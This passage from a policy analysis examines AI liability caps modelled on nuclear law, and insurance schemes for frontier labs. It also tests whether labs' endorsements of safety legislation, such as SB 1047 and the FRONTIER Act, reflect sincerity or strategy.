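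The liability cap stayed in place, but the Congressional Budget Office noted in 2008 that utilities had proposed no new plants after Three Mile Island. The 75 plants built between 1966 and 1986 had cost, on average, about three times the original estimates. According to Doane, the number of operating reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020. Protection from lawsuits may have been necessary for companies to build reactors, but it was not enough to make building them worthwhile.

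Investors have put billions of dollars into frontier labs without any cap on liability, so fear of lawsuits has not kept private money out of AI as it kept it out of nuclear power in the 1950s. This weakens the case for copying the Price-Anderson Act to encourage new AI companies.

The Act does favour newcomers in one way. Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts pay nothing into the shared pool and need at most $74 million of private insurance. A planned NuScale design would put six 77-megawatt reactors on one site, and a single policy of up to $74 million could cover all six. But total liability for such reactors is capped at $560 million, and the government pays the part of that insurance doesn't cover. Doane acknowledged that the exemption might be inequitable, since a group of small reactors can produce as much electricity as a large one. Exemptions for smaller AI developers raise a similar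 worry.

### A $1 billion cap for firms A and B

In the liability section's example, the risk of a $10 billion accident costs Firm A an average of $100 million a year and Firm B $0.3 million. A $1 billion cap would reduce these costs to $10 million for Firm A and $0.15 million for Firm B.

| Invented rule | Firm A's expected yearly cost | Firm B's expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, each pays what it can | $100 million (0.25% of revenue) | $0.3 million (0.05%) |
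| $1 billion cap | $10 million (0.025%) | $0.15 million (0.025%) |
| $1 billion cap, and a $10 million yearly fee for government cover above it | $20 million (0.05%) | $10.15 million (1.7%) |
| $1 billion cap, and a fee that matches each firm's risk above it | $100 million (0.25%) | $1.5 million (0.25%) |
| $10 billion cap, with compulsory insurance at a fair price | $100 million (0.25%) | $1.5 million (0.25%) |

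A gains $90 million a year from the $1 billion cap and B gains $150,000. B also loses its advantage over A, because the cap limits A's payments much as a shortage of assets already limited B's. The cost falls on the victims, who would get $1 billion instead of $10 billion after an accident at A, or on taxpayers if the government pays the rest.

These figures assume that A stays as careful as before, which it might not. In the liability section's example, spending $60 million a year on care reduced the chance of an accident from 4% to 1%. With a $1 billion cap, the first $30 million of that spending would save A only $20 million in expected damages. If A maximised profit, it would spend nothing on care, and the chance of an accident would be 4% instead of 1%.

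### Trout's proposal for AI

Cristian Trout proposes making developers of frontier models strictly liable for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be the only party liable and would have to carry insurance. The law would cap its liability, but well above what it could pay from its own assets.

He defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what any company pays, so a high cap with compulsory insurance puts more money at stake than unlimited liability without insurance. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make a lab any more careful, and thinks it would only make the lab do less. $200 billion is still many times what A could pay today, so a lab that endorsed this kind of cap would be accepting a heavier burden rather than asking for relief, as it would be with the $1 billion cap. Illinois's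 SB 3444 offered even more relief, since a lab that was not reckless could have owed nothing for the largest accidents.

Trout adds that the most successful labs may be those that most underestimate the danger, which makes it more useful to charge them premiums based on an insurer's estimate of the risk. He expects insurers to model the risks, inspect labs and lobby for stricter regulation, because an accident would cost them money.

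It is unclear whether anyone would sell such policies. After more than 60 years of nuclear power, private insurers offer $500 million per site. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that the market will not produce the right arrangement by itself. He recommends a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks at a few major developers, with cover from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. The mandate would bar a lab from using an insurer that it alone owns. Trout works for a company that insures AI but states that it did not fund the research.

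Exclusive liability could help B attract customers who worry about having to pay B's share of the damages. If only the developer is liable and insurance covers that liability, a customer faces no more legal risk with B than with A.

### Government as the last insurer

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government programme for losses that no insurer could cover. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a computing threshold. Trout criticises the fees that reactor owners used to pay for federal indemnity because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output, which gave owners no reason to run their plants more safely.

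To set better fees, the government would survey experts, including the labs, on the chance of various disasters. It would pay more for answers that proved more common than the respondents had predicted, which is meant to reward honesty. A lab would still want to understate its own risk, so the government could ignore a lab's answers when setting that lab's fee. Each lab could still raise its competitors' fees by calling their models dangerous. Trout intends independent experts to dilute this effect, but they would have to heavily outnumber the labs. Part of the fee revenue would match what developers spend on shared safety research.

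*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) favours a structure closer to Price-Anderson, in which the private sector covers the first layers of loss and the government covers losses above them. In return, the government could demand security measures, disclosure or contributions to a fund. A law review article, *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, also uses Price-Anderson as its model, but for more ordinary products such as medical risk tools and self-driving cars.

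### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

Regulators know where every reactor is and who owns it, but they have no similar record of downloaded or stolen copies of an AI model. It is therefore unclear who would contribute to a pool after an accident involving such a copy.

The pool would also have far fewer contributors. If eight American labs had to raise the $15.8 billion that the owners of 95 reactors can raise, each would owe almost $2 billion. This is 5% of A's yearly revenue and nearly everything B owns, so another lab's accident could bankrupt B. Payments in proportion to revenue would solve that problem, since B would owe about $15 million for every $1 billion that A paid. But B would then have little reason to watch A, the lab most likely to cause an accident.

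When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear utilities were regulated monopolies, as the anti-nuclear group NIRS points out, so they could inspect each other's plants without competing for customers. Frontier labs compete directly. If the largest labs controlled a mutual insurer, they could learn a smaller member's secrets during an inspection, or require safeguards that they already had. Trout suggests a mutual as one protection against a monopoly insurer that overcharges, but it would give the smaller lab little protection from the other members. An independent board that set the conditions of membership might protect it better.

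Reactor accidents also have physical limits. A worst-case meltdown could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but nobody can copy it or send it over the internet. aashishreddy adds that reactor designs change slowly and that investigators can trace the harm from a release back to the plant, whereas a model's contribution to a biological attack might pass through several people first. Kierans and colleagues compare AI with civilian power plants instead of nuclear weapons. This answers critics of the nuclear analogy who object that governments control weapons centrally, but accidents at power plants still have physical limits. Trout concedes that a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe either.

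*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Labs would want a broad definition if the cap were low, because the cap would then limit their liability for more kinds of accident, and a narrow one if the cap were high and insurance compulsory.

Finally, the government licensed reactors before it capped anyone's liability. Heyes argued that the cap shifts the job of preventing accidents onto the regulator, which can refuse to license a nuclear plant or shut one down. No American agency has comparable power over AI models, so a low cap adopted in 2026 would have weakened one of the few existing constraints on labs, with little to replace it. Congress could instead offer the cap in exchange for a licence, but A would need a better offer than the one in the table, where the $1 billion cap saves it $90 million a year and approval before release would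 cost it about $2 billion.

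## Which endorsements are evidence of sincerity

A lab that supports a law may intend to bind itself, or it may expect the law to protect it from competitors. Its public statement will probably be much the same either way, so evidence of its motive has to come from how the rule would affect the lab and its rivals. The table shows the results for Firms A and B as shares of annual revenue, using invented numbers. A positive figure in the fourth column means that the rule burdens B, the smaller firm, more heavily.

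| Rule | Firm A's burden | Firm B's burden | B's extra burden, in points | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every model | 5.1% | 10% | 4.9 | Yes, unless officials agree to it |
| Yearly audit, and every release waits two months | 5.03% | 6.67% | 1.6 | Yes |
| Yearly audit | 0.025% | 1.67% | 1.6 | No |
| Disclosure | 0.005% | 0.33% | 0.3 | No |
| Power to block a dangerous model | 0.025% | 0.025% | 0 | Yes, if officials act |
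| Strict liability | 0.25% | 0.05% | −0.2 | No |
| Negligence liability | 0.1% | 0.02% | −0.08 | No |
| Certificate that defeats most lawsuits | −0.07% | 0%, because B stays out | 0.07 | No |
| $1 billion cap on strict liability | −0.225% | −0.025% | 0.2 | No |

The last two rows show savings compared with ordinary liability. The row on blocking assumes that B is as likely as A to have a model blocked, and the two liability rows assume that the risk of an accident grows with use.

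*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), the standard academic comparison of these instruments, assesses disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. The table supports the warning in Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* that such rules could favour the richest companies, since approval, audits and disclosure all burden B more than A. But B's extra burden is about 15 times as large under approval as under disclosure, so a critic who is right about licences may be objecting to very little when the rule is a duty to publish documents.

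Guha and colleagues' four proposals did not include liability, the one instrument in the table that can favour the smaller firm. They also doubted that a government could run a licensing system soon, because it would need a dedicated agency and agreed testing standards, which could take years. A lab that endorses a licence therefore gives up little until the agency exists.

If A cared only about profit, it would support the certificate and the cap, which save it money, and would have little reason to fight audits or disclosure. It would be unlikely to ask for strict liability, which costs A more than it costs B. Support for approval is harder to interpret. Approval would cost A about $2 billion a year, more than three times B's revenue, so driving B out of business would not be enough to pay for it. To recover the cost, A would need the rule to keep out several firms like B, or one much larger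 firm.

### When an endorsement is evidence

Here, a sincere lab is one that would give up some profit to accept a rule that makes AI safer. Suppose there are 200 labs, half of them sincere and half interested only in profit, and that 80% of the sincere labs and 70% of the profit-seeking ones endorse a disclosure law. Of the 150 labs that endorse it, 80 are sincere. An endorsement therefore raises the probability that a lab is sincere only from 50% to 53%, so it is very weak evidence.

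Now suppose a stricter rule comes up, and only 40% of the sincere labs and 10% of the others endorse it. That makes 50 endorsements, 40 of them from sincere labs, and the chance rises to 80%. Half as many sincere labs supported the stricter rule, yet an endorsement of it reveals much more. What matters is the ratio between the two rates:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × (rate among sincere labs / rate among profit-seeking labs)

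An endorsement is strong evidence of sincerity only if a lab that cared only about profit would seldom have made it. The likelihood ratio is 8 to 7 for the disclosure law and 4 to 1 for the stricter rule, so endorsing the stricter rule is stronger evidence.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. A sceptic who gives a lab a 20% chance of being sincere should move to 50% after it endorses the stricter rule. Endorsing many weak rules does not make a lab much more believable. Five independent endorsements, each with a likelihood ratio of 8 to 7, would raise a 50% estimate to 66%, but five letters in favour of transparency probably share the same motive and so add little to the evidence from one.

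With these numbers, a refusal to endorse lowers the chance that a lab is sincere to 40% for both rules. Few sincere labs refuse to endorse the disclosure law, so a refusal is evidence of insincerity even though the law requires little.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Congressman Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, named disclosure, transparency and outside auditing as ideas that already have support from both the large developers and safety advocates. He thought Congress could move quickly on them for that reason. Because the support is shared, a lab's endorsement of these ideas is poor evidence of its sincerity.

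### Costly behaviour can be a strategy

It can be a mistake to trust a lab because it spent money on safety before any law required it. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) shows why. In its model, two firms make the same product, using either a dirty method or a clean one that costs more. Both firms know whether the clean method is slightly or much more expensive, but the government doesn't. The government would require the clean method if it knew that the extra cost was low, but it suspects that the cost is high, so it leaves the firms alone.

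One firm is better than its rival at using the clean method. It wants the government to require the method, but officials won't just take its word that the method is cheap, because they know it would benefit from the rule even if the method were expensive. So it switches to the clean method voluntarily and loses money for a while. Officials conclude that the firm would be unlikely to do this if the method were very expensive, and they impose the rule on both firms.

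In one of Denicolò's examples, a firm can profit by voluntarily switching to a clean method if a rule later makes its rival switch too. With profits scaled so that each firm earns 100 while both use the dirty method, the firm that switches alone earns 56. Once the rule applies to both, it earns 127 and its rival earns 14. The firm gives up 44 during the voluntary period and gains 27 in each later period of the same length, so it profits overall if the rule lasts more than 1.65 times as long as the voluntary period. In this version of the model, the firm gains from the rule only if the clean method raises its rival's costs by more than twice as much as its own.

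Even when the clean method is expensive, as in these figures, a firm can profit by pretending it is cheap. Officials who see a firm volunteer therefore can't be sure the method is cheap, and they will sometimes impose a rule that does more harm than good. When only a low-cost firm would volunteer, though, the rule is worth having, and the public benefits even though the firm cares only about profit.

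Denicolò's other example doesn't depend on a difference in skill. An established firm faces a newcomer that must spend 90 to enter the market. Without the rule, the newcomer would earn 100 and enter. With it, the newcomer would earn about 77 and stay out, and the established firm would earn 172 as a monopolist instead of 100. Here the voluntary spending is a way to keep a competitor out.

The oil company Arco may have followed this strategy. It developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked California to base its standards on it. Arco was the largest firm affected, and it supported the rules that the state adopted in 1992, although the industry association fought them. Denicolò cites a study by Brown, which found that the industry became more concentrated afterwards. This fits the model but does not show what Arco's managers were thinking. DuPont's early work on substitutes for CFCs is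 ambiguous in the same way.

The case of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy resembles that of Arco's petrol. Anthropic adopted expensive precautions in 2023, when no law required them, and legislators in California and New York later made large labs publish policies of the same general kind. The end of the pause pledge in 2026 also fits both the strategic and the sincere explanation. In Denicolò's model, a firm has less reason to volunteer when the government becomes less likely to regulate, and Anthropic gave the political turn against regulation as one of its reasons. A sincere lab that had hoped its rivals would have to follow might have given up then too.

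Denicolò called his conditions restrictive, and AI may not meet them. They require the rival to be much worse at complying, which is doubtful when it can read and copy the leader's published policy. His model is a reason to discount voluntary safety work as evidence of motive, but it doesn't show that the work was insincere.

### Five tests

An endorsement says more about a lab if a profit-seeking lab would have been unlikely to make it. Five features of an endorsement help to judge that:

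- The rule costs the lab a larger share of its revenue than it costs its rivals.
- The rule can stop the lab's own product.
- The lab gave its support while it could still affect the outcome.
- The lab did not ask for a liability shield, or a limit on state laws, in return.
- The lab already does what the rule requires.

If a rule doesn't raise rivals' costs more than the endorser's own, the simplest selfish explanation for the endorsement is ruled out. Few rules meet this condition when the endorser is a market leader, because larger companies can bear fixed costs more easily. Strict liability can meet it, and so can a limit on how fast the leading models improve. Smaller labs' endorsements meet it more easily. If B supported a yearly audit, for example, that would be hard to explain as an attack on A.

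A rule that can stop a lab's own product exposes the lab to a loss it can't control. The two-month delay in the table, for example, costs A a great deal and adds nothing to its protection from B.

An endorsement is stronger evidence of sincerity when it could affect whether a rule passes. A letter sent before a close vote might cause the lab to face the rule. A lab risks little by praising a strict bill that is certain to fail or an idea that no legislator has written down, or by welcoming a law on the day the governor signs it.

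If a lab asks for a shield or a limit on state laws in return, it may be accepting a duty it hardly minds to get a benefit it wants very much. The certificate in the table leaves A better off, so A's support for a package like that is very weak evidence of its concern for safety.

Whether the lab already complies is the hardest of the five tests to interpret. A lab that asks for a rule while doing the opposite looks like a hypocrite, while one that already follows the rule has shown that it will accept the burden. But a lab that already complies gives up almost nothing when the rule becomes law, and Denicolò's model shows why a selfish firm might have complied early. This test is therefore useful mainly for catching empty talk, and passing it adds little when the endorsement fails the other tests.

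### Ceilings and floors

A federal law can override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. A federal ceiling bars states from going beyond the federal rule, while a floor lets them. As a ceiling, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for most incident reports would stop California from ever requiring a report within 48 hours. As a floor, it would replace California's 15-day deadline but let any state set a shorter one.

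Section 9(b) of the bill, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, bars states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The word "new" could still lead to a lawsuit, because a state might argue that duties already in force when Congress acts are not new.

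The bill limits state law more in some areas than in others. Its auditing section also covers any requirement that a developer get outside approval before releasing a model, if the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. States therefore apparently could not create a licensing system, and the bill would not create a federal one.

States would keep control over their own purchases, protections for children, rules for businesses that use AI, and laws that do not single out AI developers. The two older California laws behind the state's lawsuit against OpenAI apply to businesses in general, so they should survive. State attorneys general could also choose to help enforce the new federal duties.

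Another section would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A lab might value that protection a good deal, since the government's use of export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026.

Obernolte's staff published the sponsors' arguments in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan said the bill gave developers "a single, clear national standard", and Obernolte said it focused on the largest companies. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), replied in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would preempt state rules immediately, while the market for federal verifiers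 would take years to develop. He also objected that the preemption had no expiry date and might affect laws that protect patients and consumers.

The bill's text supports his point about timing. Large developers would have a year after the bill became law to publish a safety framework and arrange their first audit. If Congress had passed it in December 2026, California would have immediately lost its power to enforce most of SB 53, a year before the equivalent federal duties began. Illinois would have lost less time, because its audits don't start until 2028.

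An earlier draft from June 2026 was broader, covering state laws on AI model development in general, but its preemption would have lasted only three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) said it would "federalize" the three frontier safety laws and also override California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of a law on labelling AI content. By July, the sponsors had narrowed the subjects covered and removed the three-year limit. A lab that mainly feared a strict state safety law would probably prefer the July version.

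If each further state's disclosure law adds $100,000, as in the earlier example, a ceiling saves each of the invented firms $4.9 million a year, which is 0.8% of B's revenue and 0.01% of A's. By this measure a ceiling helps the smaller firm more, so the claim that a patchwork of state laws hurts challengers has some truth. But A may have another reason to support a ceiling. If there is a 2% chance each year that a large state will require approval before release, and A can't avoid the delay by leaving that state out, A's expected cost is about $41 million a year, which a ceiling would remove.

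Lau and colleagues describe Trahan's rewrite of the bill, which would turn the ceiling into a floor and leave A exposed to the $41 million risk. Congress favors sweeping preemption less than the companies do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year halt to state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

A lab that wants stronger rules over time has a reason to prefer a federal floor, because states can then add what Congress left out. A lab may also have honest reasons to want a federal ceiling, since fifty state reporting systems would take up its safety staff's time. Support for a ceiling is therefore weak evidence that a lab is insincere, while support for a floor is better evidence of sincerity because a profit-seeking lab would rarely prefer one.

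### The records of five labs

For each lab, the table applies the five tests to one of the most demanding positions that the lab or its chief executive has publicly supported.

| Lab and position | Costs it more than rivals? | Can stop its product? | In time to matter? | Asked for in return | Already did it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, SB 1047, 2024 | More than the giants, less than exempt start-ups | Possibly, by court order | Yes | Narrower duties and enforcement | Mostly |
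| OpenAI, a federal licence, 2023 | No | Future models only | There was no bill | Exemption below a high threshold | Partly |
| Google, EU code of practice, 2025 | No | Yes | The law had already passed | An easier way to show compliance | Partly |
| Meta, White House accord, 2026 | No | No | It binds nobody | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI's Elon Musk, SB 1047, 2024 | More than the giants, less than exempt start-ups | Possibly, by court order | Yes | Nothing | No |

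Anthropic's cautious letter in favour of SB 1047 is some evidence of sincerity. It came more than a month before the governor's veto, when OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, and a lab that wanted only profit could have stayed quiet. But Anthropic had first persuaded legislators to weaken the bill, and the version it supported relied more on liability after a disaster. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 before the legislature voted in September 2025, but this is much weaker evidence, because the law can't block a model's release and mostly required what Anthropic already did.

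Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444, the Illinois liability shield, may be the best evidence of its sincerity. In the invented example, such protection would save A about $36 million a year, and companies seldom turn down savings like that. Anthropic could still have had selfish reasons, since the shield would also have helped OpenAI and Anthropic sells its products partly on its reputation for safety. But that explanation is less direct than the selfish explanation for endorsing SB 53.

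Anthropic's own draft bill of October 2026 is harder to judge. A purely selfish lab would not usually propose letting the government stop its models, but the draft's limits on that power might also protect Anthropic from another suspension like the one in June. Anthropic has also dropped a voluntary commitment that its rivals don't share. A sceptic can reasonably hold that against the company, though the decision fits the theory that labs need a law to bind them.

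OpenAI's 2023 call for licensing passes the test of whether the rule could stop a product, but it fails the timing and exemption tests, and the company later turned against the idea. The California bills it backed in September 2026 were pending at the time, so that support passes the timing test. In the same year, however, OpenAI also supported Illinois's liability shield.

Google has advocated less for regulation. It opposed SB 1047, lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act, and in March 2025 asked the White House to support federal rules that would override state laws on frontier models. It did sign the EU's code of practice, under which a failed evaluation stops a release. But signing is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, because the Act's duties applied to Google anyway and the code is the simplest way to meet them.

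Google's opposition to SB 1047 also fits poorly with the theory that large companies want regulation as a barrier to competitors. Few companies could have absorbed the bill's fixed costs more easily than Google, so if it expected the bill to shield it from competition, it should have supported it. Google may have thought the protection was worth less than the freedom it would lose, or it may have thought the bill was bad.

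Meta also opposed SB 1047, and in July 2025 it refused to sign the EU code. Its main commitment that sounds binding is the White House accord, which is voluntary and which a lab could sign for almost any reason. Refusing a code that its main rivals signed lowers the chance that Meta is willing to bind itself, but only from 50% to about 40% by the earlier arithmetic. The tests measure willingness to be bound by a rule, not honesty, and Meta has at least been consistent. Yann LeCun, its chief scientist at the time, publicly rejected the idea that frontier models threatened human survival, and a company that agreed with him could honestly oppose these laws.

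Musk's support for SB 1047 is stronger evidence of sincerity than his earlier support for a pause. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause would have held back OpenAI and hardly affected xAI, which had no model yet. By August 2024, when he publicly supported SB 1047, xAI was training very large models and had not yet published a safety framework, so the bill would have required it to change. He asked for nothing in return. But his support was only a short post, and he was in a legal fight with OpenAI, which opposed the bill.

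xAI's later conduct is mixed. It signed only the safety chapter of the EU code. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one the following month. In December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, the training data law that the June 2026 draft would have overridden. That law has little to do with catastrophic risk, so the lawsuit says more about xAI's attitude to state disclosure rules than about its view of safety.

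### Money in politics

Lobbying disclosures in the United States list how much a company spent and which bills it lobbied on, but not which side it took, so a large total is compatible with any motive. Election spending is easier to interpret because political groups usually announce what they want.

Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one national framework in place of state laws, and the first candidate it tried to defeat was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but his donation still weakens the company's case that it welcomed state laws as a step towards a national standard. Meta set up its own committees in 2025 and pledged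 tens of millions of dollars to support industry-friendly state candidates.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger ones. Carson, who criticised the FRONTIER Act's ceiling, helps to lead the group, so ARI is not a neutral judge between the labs. Anthropic announced the donation less than two weeks before it withdrew its pause pledge.

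Spending against safety laws is fairly good evidence that a lab doesn't want to be bound. In the invented example, a ceiling on state law is worth $41 million a year to A, so a selfish company could easily justify spending tens of millions to get one. Spending in favour of safety laws is weaker evidence than it looks, because a firm in Denicolò's model would also pay for a rule that hurt its rivals more than itself. Anthropic's position on state laws, which accompanied its spending, strengthens its case, because a lab that wanted modest rules to hold back competitors would normally also want a ceiling to keep those rules modest.

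Musk spent more than a quarter of a billion dollars on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Donald Trump. He had many interests besides AI, so that spending isn't reliable evidence of xAI's view of regulation.

### Mixed motives and weak bills

A lab's motives for endorsing a rule can be mixed. Its safety researchers may want a law to restrain it, its lawyers may like the same law because it is cheap to follow, and both may approve the same letter. A chief executive may believe in the danger and also notice that the proposed rule would be hard on a rival. The arithmetic still works if "sincere" means that the lab would support the rule even without its selfish reasons. But nobody outside the company can test this, and people inside it may not know the answer.

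The tests can also make a sincere lab look selfish when its objection is correct. If Anthropic was right that SB 1047's inexperienced new agency might require the wrong precautions, a sincere lab should have opposed the agency, as a selfish one would, because a strict rule that doesn't work is no safer than a mild one.

A better reason for a sincere lab to support a weak bill is that it might pass. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that the bill was not perfect but that the country needed one "that can actually pass this Congress". Suppose a strict bill would remove ten units of risk and has a 5% chance of becoming law, while a weak one would remove three and has a 50% chance. On average, the strict bill would remove half a unit of risk and the weak one would remove one and a half. A lab that cared only about safety would put its effort into the weak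 bill, unless passing it would use up the only chance to legislate for years.

Sincere and insincere labs are both likely to support a weak bill, so that support should barely change an observer's opinion of a lab. It is a mistake to treat it as either a trick or proof of virtue.

The same defence can apply to a lab that accepts federal preemption of state laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before he persuaded Trahan, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to support a bill. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that trade groups backed the June draft, while unions and consumer groups attacked its preemption. Perhaps no Republican would have signed a bill without preemption, so a sincere lab could have accepted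 it to get any federal law at all.

That defence becomes less convincing if a federal bill could pass without overriding stricter state laws. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Trahan may pursue a bill without Obernolte that sets a federal minimum and lets states go further, though the president could still veto it. If such a bill has a real chance of passing, a lab that supports it will have accepted federal rules without protection from stricter state ones. A lab that supported the July version but opposes this one will have to explain which of its reasons for wanting a federal law no longer applies.
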